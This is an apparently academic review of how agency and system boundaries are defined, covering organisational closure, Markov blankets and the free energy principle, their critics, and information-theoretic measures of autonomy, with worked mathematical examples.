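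How well the flame meets the asymmetry criterion depends on how we describe it. Hot air rises from the flame and draws in fresh oxygen. If we treat the airflow as one more variable, flame and air influence each other. If we treat it as a condition on how they interact, the flame changes that condition in a way that keeps itself alight. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses between these descriptions. They can reply that a draught is continuous while the diver's jump happens at a particular time, but this helps only if all actions are intermittent.

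A hurricane is a harder case for individuality. Warm, moist air rises and releases heat as its vapour condenses, which lowers the pressure and draws in more moist air. The rotating wind channels this inflow, and the inflow maintains the wind, so the storm makes at least one of its own constraints. A defender of closure can answer that closure requires a network of constraints. The hurricane more clearly fails the asymmetry condition. Larger winds carry it along, and it does nothing to reach warm water or to leave cold water. It also stirs up cold water from below, which weakens it. So a storm that breaks up over land hasn't failed at anything it was doing.

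A thermostat fails the individuality and normativity conditions because it doesn't make its own casing or switch, and its owner chooses the temperature. It does have something like asymmetry, since closing the switch changes how the boiler and the room interact. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) exclude the Watt governor, a similar device, for a different reason. They require a system to compress its own microscopic details into a few variables that guide it, and in their view the governor's direct mechanical linkage compresses nothing. They also exclude deep learning systems, which do compress, because the designers of these systems choose the objective.

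The origin of a goal is a doubtful test, however, because a bacterium didn't choose its goals either. It inherited a chemotaxis pathway that natural selection had shaped. A better test is whether the system's continued existence depends on achieving the goal. A thermostat remains intact if it lets the room get cold, whereas a bacterium that never finds food breaks down.

The bacterium meets all three conditions, but Barandiaran and colleagues specify one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. They hold that the whole system must regulate its interactions, and that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts as an external constraint. A pathway that ran from receptors to motors without influence from metabolism would be such a subsystem, even if it reliably led the cell to food. They leave open how to classify reflexes, which raise the same problem.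 If we apply their requirement strictly, some swimming bacteria may not be agents.

### Goals other than survival

Fulda calls the approach just described constitutive, because it defines agency by how a system is made. He argues that it gives the wrong account of goals. An animal can try to catch an insect, miss and go on living, so failing at a goal is different from failing to exist. When we explain behavior by goals, we can also work out what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. We can't work this out from the fact that cheetahs must eat to survive.

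The objection about the insect is weaker against the 2009 definition, which requires only that an action help maintain some of the system's processes. A missed meal can then be a small failure. The objection about the cheetah is stronger, because a list of mutually dependent processes doesn't include the means an animal would use in a new situation.

The alternative is a dynamical strategy, which Fulda traces to philosopher Denis Walsh. It defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach and maintain across many conditions by selecting from a range of possible responses. Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Honey and milk are both viscous despite having different molecules, and physicists study viscous flow without defining it molecule by molecule. He proposes using the dynamical strategy to define agency and closure of constraints to explain how organisms physically achieve it.

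If Fulda is right, a self-made boundary isn't part of the definition of agency, though every known organism may depend on one to be an agent. But using the dynamical strategy still means attributing goals to a system, and that system has to be specified. The strategy also has trouble with guided missiles, which reach their targets by varying their paths. Fulda excludes them because designers gave them their goals, but that is a fact about their history rather than about how they move.

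### The regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues have a further reason to insist that agents make their own boundaries:

1. An agent requires a difference between itself and its surroundings.
2. Suppose that an outside agent must always define this difference.
3. The outside agent also requires a difference between itself and its surroundings, so yet another agent must define that one.
4. The series never ends, so there is never an agent in a position to define anything.

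The idea comes partly from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people give artefacts their identity, while organisms have their own. Living things can end the series because they distinguish themselves from their surroundings without an observer.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, distinguish this regress from one about how acts begin. A movement comes from muscles, which respond to motor neurons, which respond to the motor cortex, and it is hard to say where this chain of causes starts. They think it could start with a cause that arises inside the system. But "inside" presupposes a boundary, so explaining how acts begin does not solve the problem of the boundary.

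The regress argument shows only that outside agents can't have defined every agent's boundary, which is too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. People could still define a robot's boundary, provided that they have boundaries of their own. The argument also relies on the assumption that if a boundary is relative to something, someone must have assigned it. A train's speed is relative to the track, but the train has that speed even if nobody is there to observe it. Someone who thinks that agency depends on a frame, as Abel and colleagues do, can likewise hold that no other agent has to create the frame.

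### Which processes count

Self-production stops the regress as stated. In the minimal cell, the catalyst would leak away without the membrane whether or not anyone had grouped the two together. It is less clear whether self-production determines a unique boundary.

As worded, the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't distinguish one system from two. If the processes of two bacteria in separate dishes are listed together, every process on the list depends on another and enables another, so the pair qualifies as one network. Requiring every process to depend, directly or indirectly, on every other would separate the bacteria, but it could also include parts of an organism's environment. A beaver's dam decays unless the beaver repairs it, and the beaver depends on the pond behind the dam. If this dependence counts, the dam is part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues ask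 whether features of the environment that depend on the agent belong to it, but they don't settle the matter.

The result also depends on which variables we start with. In the minimal cell, let us replace food with a variable $k$ that equals 1 when food and membrane are both present or both absent. The three variables $c$, $m$ and $k$ describe the same eight states, and the rule becomes

$$c_{t+1} = c_t\, m_t\, k_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } m_t = k_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad k_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } m_t = k_t \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

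Each variable now depends on the other two, so the whole world satisfies the requirement of mutual dependence and no environment is left. One can reasonably object that $k$ isn't a process, because nothing produces a match between food and membrane in the way that a catalyst produces fat. But excluding $k$ for this reason means that the list of processes has to come from chemistry before the search for closure can begin.

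Whether we can see a system producing its own constraints also depends on the timescale. Following earlier work, López-Díaz and Gershenson consider each constraint at two timescales, one at which it acts and another at which the system makes or repairs it. An enzyme may act in a thousandth of a second and last for hours. Over one second, the cell's enzymes and the flame's wick are both already in place. We have to watch for hours to see that the cell makes its enzymes, whereas the flame doesn't make its wick.

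Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that can almost automatically identify the system, its environment and its norms in a model with unlabelled variables. They say their definition can't do this yet. Ohmura and colleagues report that Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that their definition is difficult to formalise, and proposed treating agency as an outside observer's interpretation. Horibe and Suzuki try to separate a system's own organisation from an observer's description of it, but acknowledge that their measures are still external evaluations.

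None of this restarts the regress, because the membrane holds whether or not a biologist lists the processes. Once someone has specified the processes and the timescale, self-production means there is a fact about where the boundary lies, but it doesn't determine which processes or timescale to use.

### A closed system without senses

Even if closure gave a cell a definite boundary, it might not make the cell an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson take a diagram of a cell and delete parts of it to argue that closure doesn't make the cell an agent.

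Their diagrams represent what a cell needs to make itself. They build on the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's (F, A)-systems, where F stands for fabrication (making components) and A for assembly (joining components into working parts). The arrows show which materials become which products and which parts carry out each change. Instructions, such as genetic sequences, specify what to make. A diagram is closed if the cell itself produces every part that carries out a change.

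López-Díaz and Gershenson add to this a chain in which external signals lead to internal signals, which lead to responses. The cell makes the machinery for both steps from its own components and instructions. They attribute a basic form of agency to the complete system.

When they delete this chain and its instructions, the remaining system still fabricates and assembles every part it needs to continue. They call it autonomous because it regenerates the constraints it depends on to exist. But it has no explicit way to register a change outside and adjust to it. They think agency requires a system to alter its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what may happen, using an organisation that it maintains itself. The reduced system lacks the variables to do this, so they don't count it as fully an agent.

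They also translate the diagrams into probabilities. The complete system has thirteen variables at each time, and the reduced one has eight because it leaves out the five for sensing and response. In their formula for the complete system, sensing and response depend on the cell's self-manufacturing parts, but those parts never depend on signals or responses. Summing the probabilities over the five sensing and response variables therefore gives exactly the formula for the reduced system.

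This supports their claim that closure and sensing are separable, since the deletion makes no difference to self-production. It also exposes a weakness in their example of an agent. As written, the responses neither help the cell to survive nor change the signals it receives, so the complete system wouldn't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent's adjustments help to maintain it. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the formula as only one way to realise the diagram, so someone could add the missing influences, but without them the argument doesn't show what sensing contributes to agency.

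Horibe and Suzuki describe an example of anticipation in a real bacterium. *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by turning down genes for respiration before oxygen runs out. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. The anticipation helps each cell, but revising it took many generations. If an agent has to revise its own expectations, the lineage fits that description better than the single bacterium does.

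Someone who thinks closure is enough can reply that the deletion removes only the explicit sensors. The reduced system still takes in material, and its own earlier products still affect what it does with that material. In a physical cell, this could amount to sensing and response. If a shortage inside the cell made the membrane let in more food, the membrane would detect the shortage and correct it without a separate sensor or effector. The arms of a Watt governor also do both jobs. López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves accept an argument by the theoretical biologist A. H. Louie that anticipation is already implicit in closed organisations. If that is right, it is hard to see why a system that keeps its closure should lose all its anticipation along with its sensors.

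The defender can add that closure could hardly last without regulation. Food and temperature vary, membranes leak, and a cell that never adjusted would soon die. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly argue that an organism's fragility eventually forces it to regulate its exchanges with its environment.

This is a good reason to expect closed systems to be agents in a changing world, but it doesn't make closure sufficient for agency. The three-variable cell is closed, but it never adjusts anything. It persists as long as it has food and dies if the food stops. The reply works better against the demand for separate sensors, because a cell that regulated its intake through its membrane would respond to its own needs without separate sensors.

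## Boundaries defined by statistical independence

A cell's membrane holds its chemicals together, and it also limits what can influence what. A sugar molecule outside the cell can affect an enzyme inside only by way of something in the membrane. Statistical accounts of boundaries keep the limit on influence and ignore the chemistry, so they could apply to a brain or a cloud of particles as well as to a cell. They define a boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent for anyone who knows its values:

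$$p(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket})\; p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

Put in bits, the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, given the blanket, is 0.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, sets a second coin to match it with 90% reliability, and sets a third to match the second equally reliably. The first and third coins agree 82% of the time, so they share 0.32 bits of information. But if we know the second coin shows heads, the third has a 90% chance of showing heads whatever the first one shows, so the second coin is a Markov blanket between the other two.

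### Sensory and active states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to a theory of life. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argues that a blanket is almost inevitable wherever parts interact only over short distances, because distant parts can then influence each other only through the parts between them. He takes the term from the study of networks whose arrows run from causes to effects. A variable's blanket in such a network consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects. These other causes are included because knowing an effect can make its causes informative about each other, as in the earlier example where knowing whether two coins match lets either one reveal the other.

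Friston then divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which it doesn't. In his scheme, the sensory states affect the inside, and the inside affects the active states, which affect the outside. If this works, nobody has to label the sensors and effectors in advance. Given a blanket, we only need to check which of its variables the outside influences.

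But the definition of a blanket treats its two sides alike. If we swap the labels "inside" and "outside", the independence still holds, and the sensors become effectors and vice versa. So the test can sort a blanket's variables into sensors and effectors only after someone has said which side is the agent.

Friston's larger claim, known as the free energy principle, is that the inside of any system with a blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely inside state and a most likely outside state, and he treats the inside state as the system's estimate of the outside one. He also holds that the active states will appear to preserve the system.

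### A soup of 128 particles

Friston tested these ideas on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles, which he compares to large molecules. Each particle has a position and an electrochemical state described by three variables. Particles within one unit of each other influence each other's electrochemical states. They also repel each other strongly and, if their states are in step, attract each other more weakly. Another force pulls all the particles toward the centre. Friston prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles from influencing the electrochemical states of the others. With most settings, the soup settled after about 1,000 simulated seconds into a cluster whose particles kept moving.

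To find a blanket, he ran the soup for 2,048 seconds and recorded which particles had influenced which at any point in the last 256. He put the results in a table $A$, with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if particle $i$ had influenced particle $j$, and computed

$$B = A + A^{\mathsf T} + A^{\mathsf T}A$$

For any chosen set of particles, the three terms pick out the particles it influences, the particles that influence it, and the other particles that influence the first group. The main eigenvector of $B$ gives each particle a score, which is highest in the most densely connected cluster. Friston took the eight highest scorers as the inside and all the other particles that $B$ linked to them as the blanket. The blanket contained 38 particles, and the remaining 82 were outside. The eight inside particles sat close together with the blanket around them, and the active particles supported the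 sensory ones, much as a cell's internal skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane.

He then used the electrochemical states of the inside particles to predict the movements of the outside ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the outside movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 outside particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the control, which he calculates would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. In a second test, he stopped the sensory, active or inside particles, one group at a time, from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states, and the structure fell apart in each case.

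This is good evidence that the cluster depends on interactions among its parts, but weaker evidence that Friston discovered a boundary in the dynamics. He chose the number eight and the window of 256 seconds. The eigenvector ranks the particles in any soup, whatever its dynamics, so the method will always return an inside. Table $A$ records which particles influenced which, so the procedure finds where direct influence is missing but doesn't test the equation that defines a blanket.

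Friston accepts that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells. He suggests that living things may have blankets with unusually low entropy, meaning the blanket's state varies little, but points out that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He adds that living systems move among their possible states while returning to a limited number of them.

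### Three noisy variables

In the three-coin example, a missing direct connection produced a Markov blanket, but each coin was set only once. The parts of a living system keep changing, so a missing connection between them may not produce a blanket.

Let $y$ be the outside, $b$ the blanket and $x$ the inside. Each decays toward zero at rate 1 while random pushes keep it moving, and influence runs one way, from $y$ to $b$ to $x$, with strength 1:

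$$\begin{aligned} dy &= -y\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_1 \\ db &= (y-b)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_2 \\ dx &= (b-x)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_3 \end{aligned}$$

The terms $dW_1$, $dW_2$ and $dW_3$ are independent random pushes. Inside and outside never touch. In the long run the three variables follow a joint bell curve, and for such variables, inside and outside are independent given the blanket exactly when this quantity is zero:

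$$\operatorname{cov}(y,x \mid b) = \operatorname{cov}(y,x) - \frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,b)\,\operatorname{cov}(b,x)}{\operatorname{var}(b)}$$

We can find each term by using the fact that variances and covariances no longer change in the long run:

$$\begin{aligned} 0 &= -2\operatorname{var}(y) + 2 &&\Rightarrow\ \operatorname{var}(y) = 1 \\ 0 &= \operatorname{var}(y) - 2\operatorname{cov}(y,b) &&\Rightarrow\ \operatorname{cov}(y,b) = \tfrac12 \\ 0 &= 2\operatorname{cov}(y,b) - 2\operatorname{var}(b) + 2 &&\Rightarrow\ \operatorname{var}(b) = \tfrac32 \\ 0 &= \operatorname{cov}(y,b) - 2\operatorname{cov}(y,x) &&\Rightarrow\ \operatorname{cov}(y,x) = \tfrac14 \\ 0 &= \operatorname{cov}(y,x) + \operatorname{var}(b) - 2\operatorname{cov}(b,x) &&\Rightarrow\ \operatorname{cov}(b,x) = \tfrac78 \end{aligned}$$

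The covariance given the blanket is therefore

$$\frac14 - \frac{\frac12\cdot\frac78}{\frac32} = \frac14 - \frac{7}{24} = -\frac1{24}$$

so $b$ is not a Markov blanket, even though every influence passes through it.

Knowing the blanket's present state isn't enough, because the inside responds to what the blanket was doing a moment ago. Suppose the blanket is at 1. If the inside is high, the blanket has probably been high for a while, so its present value is probably left over from before. If the inside is low, the blanket has probably just risen, which suggests that the outside is pushing it up now. A high inside therefore suggests a lower outside, which explains the minus sign.

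The failure is small in this case. Inside and outside share about 0.024 bits, and knowing the blanket reduces this to about 0.001 bits. But the failure grows with the strength of the influence. At strength 10, knowing the blanket, the supposed boundary, increases the information they share from 0.13 bits to 0.26 bits.

Now suppose that neighbours influence each other equally, with strength 1/2 in both directions:

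$$\begin{aligned} dy &= (\tfrac12 b - y)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_1 \\ db &= (\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 x - b)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_2 \\ dx &= (\tfrac12 b - x)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_3 \end{aligned}$$

The same method gives $\operatorname{cov}(y,x) = 1/2$, $\operatorname{cov}(y,b) = \operatorname{cov}(b,x) = 1$ and $\operatorname{var}(b) = 2$. The covariance of $y$ and $x$ given the blanket $b$ is $1/2 - (1 \times 1)/2 = 0$, so the blanket is exact.

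The symmetric system is at equilibrium in the physicist's sense that a film of it would look the same run backwards. In the one-way system, changes in the outside tend to come first, so a viewer could tell which way the film was running. The symmetry that gives the first system an exact blanket also makes $b$ respond to each side exactly as much as it acts on it, so nothing distinguishes a sensor from an effector.

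### How common are blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, press this criticism for a whole class of systems. They study linear equations like the ones above, but with four groups of variables: outside $y$, sensory $s$, active $a$ and inside $x$. The inside doesn't directly influence the outside or the sensory states, and the outside doesn't directly influence the inside or the active states. They then examine $H$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, because a blanket exists exactly when its entry $H_{yx}$ is zero. For weak influences and noise of the size used above,

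$$H_{yx} \approx -\tfrac14\left(C_{ys}C_{xs}^{\mathsf T} + C_{ya}C_{xa}^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

where $C_{ys}$ is the strength with which the sensory states influence the outside, and so on. The entry is generally not zero if a blanket variable acts on both sides at once. A muscle might do so, since it moves an object and also changes the state of the nerves that control it.

If $b$ drives both $y$ and $x$ with strength $c$, and only noise drives $b$, the covariance of inside and outside is $c^2/2$, and their covariance given the blanket's present state is $c^2/4$. Both sides still reflect the blanket's earlier states, so conditioning on its present state removes only half of their covariance.

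Aguilera and colleagues find exceptions. Perfectly symmetric influences give an exact blanket. Weak influences give a good approximation if they run in a one-way circle, or if the blanket has two layers, one touching the outside and the other the inside. Otherwise, an exact blanket requires the strengths of the influences to cancel by coincidence. They think this is a serious problem because living things depend on asymmetric exchanges of matter, energy and information with their surroundings.

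One possible reply is that blankets need only hold approximately, and that they do when coupling is weak. The one-way chain supports this. At coupling strength $c$, the covariance given the blanket is $-c^4/(16+8c^2)$, while the ordinary covariance is $c^2/4$. At strength 0.1, conditioning on the blanket removes all but about 1/400 of the covariance. But when a blanket variable drives both sides, half the covariance remains after conditioning on the blanket, however weak the influence. Weak coupling also suits agency poorly, since a very weakly coupled system barely responds to its environment or affects it.

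Heins and Da Costa (2022) offer a better reply in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They agree that missing connections alone don't guarantee a blanket, and they work out what else is needed. The average motion of a noisy system has two components. One moves the system toward more probable states and offsets the spreading effect of the noise. The other, solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, like a walker circling a hill without climbing it. Missing connections do guarantee a blanket if there is no solenoidal flow between different variables. The symmetric three-variable system has no solenoidal flow, while the one-way system has some between every pair of variables.

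That condition is strict, but Heins and Da Costa also derive a looser one. Suppose that no circulation links the outside and sensory states to the active and inside states. A blanket then exists if and only if

$$Q_{ys}H_{sx} = 0$$

where $Q_{ys}$ describes the circulation between outside and sensory states, and $H_{sx}$ the direct statistical dependence between sensory and inside states. With one sensory variable, one of the two has to be zero. With thousands, each could involve only a few sensory variables, and those few would rarely coincide. A membrane with receptors all over its surface might therefore have a blanket, or nearly have one, when a three-variable model doesn't.

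This is a reasonable argument about large systems with short-range interactions, but it doesn't yet show that any organism has a blanket. Heins and Da Costa say that whether blankets are rare depends on which systems one expects to find in nature, and that someone still has to check the conditions in realistic models. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (2022), Aguilera and Buckley still hold that the feedback in living systems makes blankets highly unusual.

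The criticism also applies to Friston's claim about inference. In the one-way example, the most likely outside state $y$ given the blanket is $b/3$, and the most likely inside state $x$ is $7b/12$. The first is therefore always 4/7 of the second, although the system has no Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues prove that, in general, such a fixed relation between inside and outside neither requires a blanket nor follows from one. They also object that the principle describes the average motion for a given blanket state, which leaves out the history that determines how a particular system moves.

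### Using the blanket's history

If inside and outside fail to be independent because a blanket's present state doesn't record its past, the obvious remedy is to condition on the past as well. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given only the present sensory and active states, and often reason to expect dependence. Under mild assumptions, however, inside and outside are independent given the whole history of those states.

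The one-way example shows why. Once we know the full history of $b$, the only remaining uncertainty about $x$ comes from its own random pushes, which are independent of $y$, so the −1/24 becomes 0. The same holds when $b$ drives both sides, however strong the influences are. Independence fails when both sides drive $b$, as in the symmetric example. The history of $b$ then carries information about the sum of $x$ and $y$, so a high value inside suggests a low value outside. The covariance is about −0.05 given the history, although it is 0 given the present state alone. Separate sensory and active states avoid this problem if the outside drives only the sensory states and the inside drives only the active ones.

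This seems to be the right repair for the mathematics, but it makes a blanket less useful for finding agents. In a one-way chain of ten variables with independent noise, conditioning on the history of any of the middle eight makes the variables before it independent of those after it. So a single system can have many such boundaries, and we need another reason to say that one of them encloses an agent. A history also has no location, and it can't be fully recovered from a physical boundary such as a membrane, which keeps no trace of most of what happened to it last week.

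### Is the blanket in the model or in the world?

*Multiscale integration* identifies a cell's Markov blanket with its plasma membrane. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object to this kind of claim whether or not the statistical independence holds.

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a model. Suppose a model says that a storm lowers the air pressure, which lowers the reading on a barometer. The pressure is the reading's blanket. If we leave the pressure out of the model, the storm becomes the reading's blanket, although the barometer hasn't changed. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world that physically separates a system from its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that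 the literature treats Pearl blankets as if they were Friston blankets, and so mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world.

They draw a parallel distinction between two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists use blankets as tools for describing a system, or describe an organism as using a model that has them. In "inference within a model", the organism itself is a model of its environment, and a blanket marks where it ends. Defenders of blankets can keep the original, uncontroversial notion, which doesn't settle where minds or organisms end. Or they can add premises about what exists, but then their conclusions about those boundaries depend on the premises, not on the mathematics alone.

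The realist's best answer, I think many readers will feel, is that a mathematical description can be true of something.

The figure of −1/24 describes the long-run behaviour of the three variables, and anyone who recorded them for long enough would get it. Ramstead (2021) criticises both of Bruineberg and colleagues' distinctions in *The empire strikes back*. Kiefer and Hohwy also challenge Bruineberg and colleagues' view of blankets in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. A realist can add that a general theory of agents needn't identify a single boundary. If organs and animals both have boundaries, a method that finds both is working properly.

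These replies do answer the charge that independence exists only on paper. They don't show that a blanket is the boundary of anything, because independence also depends on which variables we use. In the one-way example, let us redefine the inside as $x' = x + y/20$. Its equation is

$$dx' = (b - x')\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_3 + \tfrac{\sqrt2}{20}\,dW_1$$

so $b$ still drives it and $y$ still doesn't appear. But the covariance of $x'$ and $y$ given $b$ is $-1/24 + (1/20)(5/6) = 0$, since the variance of $y$ given $b$ is 5/6. The same process now has an exact blanket, around an "inside" that includes a twentieth of the outside. Nobody would call this an organism. We reject it because we already have a view about which variables belong together, and this is the kind of extra premise that Bruineberg and colleagues have in mind.

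*The Emperor Is Naked*, a response by Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), treats whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets as a central question, and ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of both blankets and the free energy principle. Drawing on the biological view that defines organisms by organisational closure, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that people have confused the process by which a closed system distinguishes itself from its surroundings with having a Markov blanket.

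### Agents that move

So far the inside, the blanket and the outside have each been a fixed set of variables. In 2023 Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued that Markov blankets can't be the boundaries of agents because animals move. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it senses. If the variables of a model describe small regions of space at particular times, a Markov blanket has to enclose a fixed set of these regions. If the set includes both landing places, it includes some empty air. If it includes neither, it leaves out the grasshopper after the hop. The blanket can't be chosen after seeing which way the grasshopper goes, because it is a property of the whole probability distribution, which covers both hops.

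The problem arises when a thing's path depends on its surroundings, which is true of nearly everything that people call an agent. It doesn't arise for a rock that never moves or a planet on a predictable path. Demski saw that one solution was to use a model with a variable for the agent at each moment, wherever it is. But anyone who can write down such a model has already found the agent and doesn't need a blanket to identify it.

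Friston's soup avoids the difficulty by attaching its variables to particles instead of places, so the blanket moves with its particles. This wouldn't work for long with an animal, because an animal keeps replacing its molecules.

John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity calculated from the state of the world that makes two other parts of the world independent, not just a set of the variables that a physical model starts with. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is such a quantity, even though different regions of space determine it at different times. Wentworth then raised an objection to his own reply. Choosing these quantities seems to require knowing where the agent is, so the simplest version of the idea is incomplete.

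Demski disagreed with the objection, answering that one can know that surface temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the surface is. He added a note to his post saying that his argument had wrongly assumed a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model, and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

The retraction was only partial, because Demski still saw a problem. If a blanket can be any quantity, it may lose its place in the network of causes and effects, and he wanted boundaries to have inputs and outputs. This matters particularly for Friston's scheme, which sorts blanket variables into sensory and active states by whether the outside influences them. That is clear for a region of space or a particle, but harder to determine for "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that is", since a gust of wind can change this quantity by warming the grasshopper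 or by moving it somewhere warmer.

Wentworth's reply shows that a moving agent can have a blanket, but not how to find one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) proposes a method for detecting blankets that change over time. With such a blanket, a region of space can be outside the grasshopper at one moment and inside it at the next. Biehl goes further and replaces the blanket with patterns that run through the variables.

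If the boundary can change over time, we have to choose a rule for how it can change. Imagine a row of lamps in which one lamp, chosen at random, lights up each second. Without a rule, we could label the lit lamp the inside and its neighbours the blanket, and count them as a single object that jumps around the row. To exclude this object we could, for example, require the inside at one moment to overlap or influence the inside at the next. The rule has to be strict enough to exclude the jumping light but loose enough to keep track of a grasshopper when it hops. We also have to choose the small-scale variables that the labels apply to, which in this example are the lamps.

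## Measures of how far a system determines its own future

One way to choose among a system's many possible boundaries is to score what lies inside each one by how far it determines its own future, then choose the boundary with the highest score. This does not require anyone to specify a goal. In *Emergence, Intrinsic Structure of Information, and Agenthood*, Polani (2006) discussed ways to characterise emergence that likewise depend only on a system's own information dynamics.

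### Autonomy and closure

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost developed the basic measures in two papers, published in 2006 and 2008. Let $S$ be the system's present state, $S'$ its next state and $E$ the present state of the environment. The first measure of autonomy is

$$I(S;S')$$

which is the number of bits that the system's present state gives about its next one. But a system can score well on this merely because its surroundings are steady. The second measure therefore credits the environment with everything it can predict, and counts only what the system's own state adds:

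$$I(S;S' \mid E)$$

*Autonomy* (Bertschinger et al., 2008) uses the environment's whole history here, but the environment's present state is enough for the small examples below. The paper recommends the second measure when the system can't influence its environment. It recommends the first when the system fully controls its environment, because the environment's state then reflects only what the system did earlier.

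A system is informationally closed when

$$I(E;S' \mid S) = 0$$

The quantity on the left is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system, which is trivially zero if the two have nothing to do with each other. Closure is more interesting when the environment does predict the system's next state, but the system's present state already contains the same information. Non-trivial closure measures this by subtraction:

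$$I(E;S') - I(E;S' \mid S)$$

It also equals the first autonomy measure minus the second, because there are two ways to divide up what the system and environment jointly reveal about $S'$:

$$I(S,E;S') = I(S;S') + I(E;S' \mid S) = I(E;S') + I(S;S' \mid E)$$

Some flowers open each morning by an internal clock. The light outside helps predict whether such a flower will be open in an hour, but the clock predicts it just as well. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) reports that the 2006 paper suggested non-trivial closure may capture an abstract notion of modelling, which doesn't require an explicit representation inside the system. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) goes much further and equates a process's level of consciousness with its degree of non-trivial closure.

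### Three one-bit systems

Suppose the system and its environment are one bit each, and each bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1.

- The frozen bit never changes. Its environment is a fair coin that someone tosses again at every step.
- The copier takes on its environment's value at every step. The environment never changes, and the copier already matches it.
- The flipper changes its value whenever a fair coin shows heads. Someone tosses the coin again at every step.

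| System | $I(S;S')$ | $I(S;S' \mid E)$ | $I(E;S' \mid S)$ | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flipper | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The frozen bit's present state determines its next one, and the coin does not affect it. The copier's present state also predicts its next one perfectly, but so does the environment, so the copier's own state adds no information once we know the environment. The flipper's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if we know only its present state or only the coin. The two together determine it, so each adds 1 bit of information once we know the other.

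The two autonomy measures therefore give the copier and the flipper opposite scores, and each score is defensible. The copier is perfectly predictable from its own state, but only because its environment doesn't change. The flipper appears random when viewed without its environment, yet its next value always depends on its present one. The only system that gets the top score on both measures is the frozen bit, which does nothing. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also titled *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory, and a frozen bit only retains its value.

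Like any mutual information, the scores also depend on the starting probabilities. If we know that the frozen bit is 1, all four scores are 0, though the bit still follows the same rule.

### Different causes, same record

Two other systems would leave exactly the same record as the copier, in which the environment controls the system. In one, the system never changes and the environment copies it, so the system controls the environment. In the other, neither bit influences the other, and two frozen bits happen to match. In all three cases both bits keep the same value forever, so the scores are always 1, 0, 0 and 1, even though control differs.

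Bertschinger and his co-authors recognised this ambiguity and defined a "causal" measure of autonomy to resolve it when the interaction structure is known. An experimenter could also resolve it by flipping the system's bit. The copier would return to its old value at the next step. The controlling system and the frozen twin would both keep their new values, but only the controlling system's environment would change to match. The flipper is still a problem because its next state depends on the bit and the coin together, so the result cannot be assigned to either one alone.

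Closure has the same weakness. *Community First Theory* applies closure to dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, and reports that 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings early on, while 27% were informationally closed by the time there were eight cells. The paper interprets this as individuality arising from the community. But a closed cell can still respond to its siblings if its own state already predicts their influence, as the copier's does.

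Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, makes interventions part of the definition of an individual in cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Interventions can distinguish two copies of a pattern with identical contents, because a change to one copy needn't affect the other. They also exclude some spurious individuals, such as a window sliding across empty space, which would otherwise count as something that persists because its contents never change.

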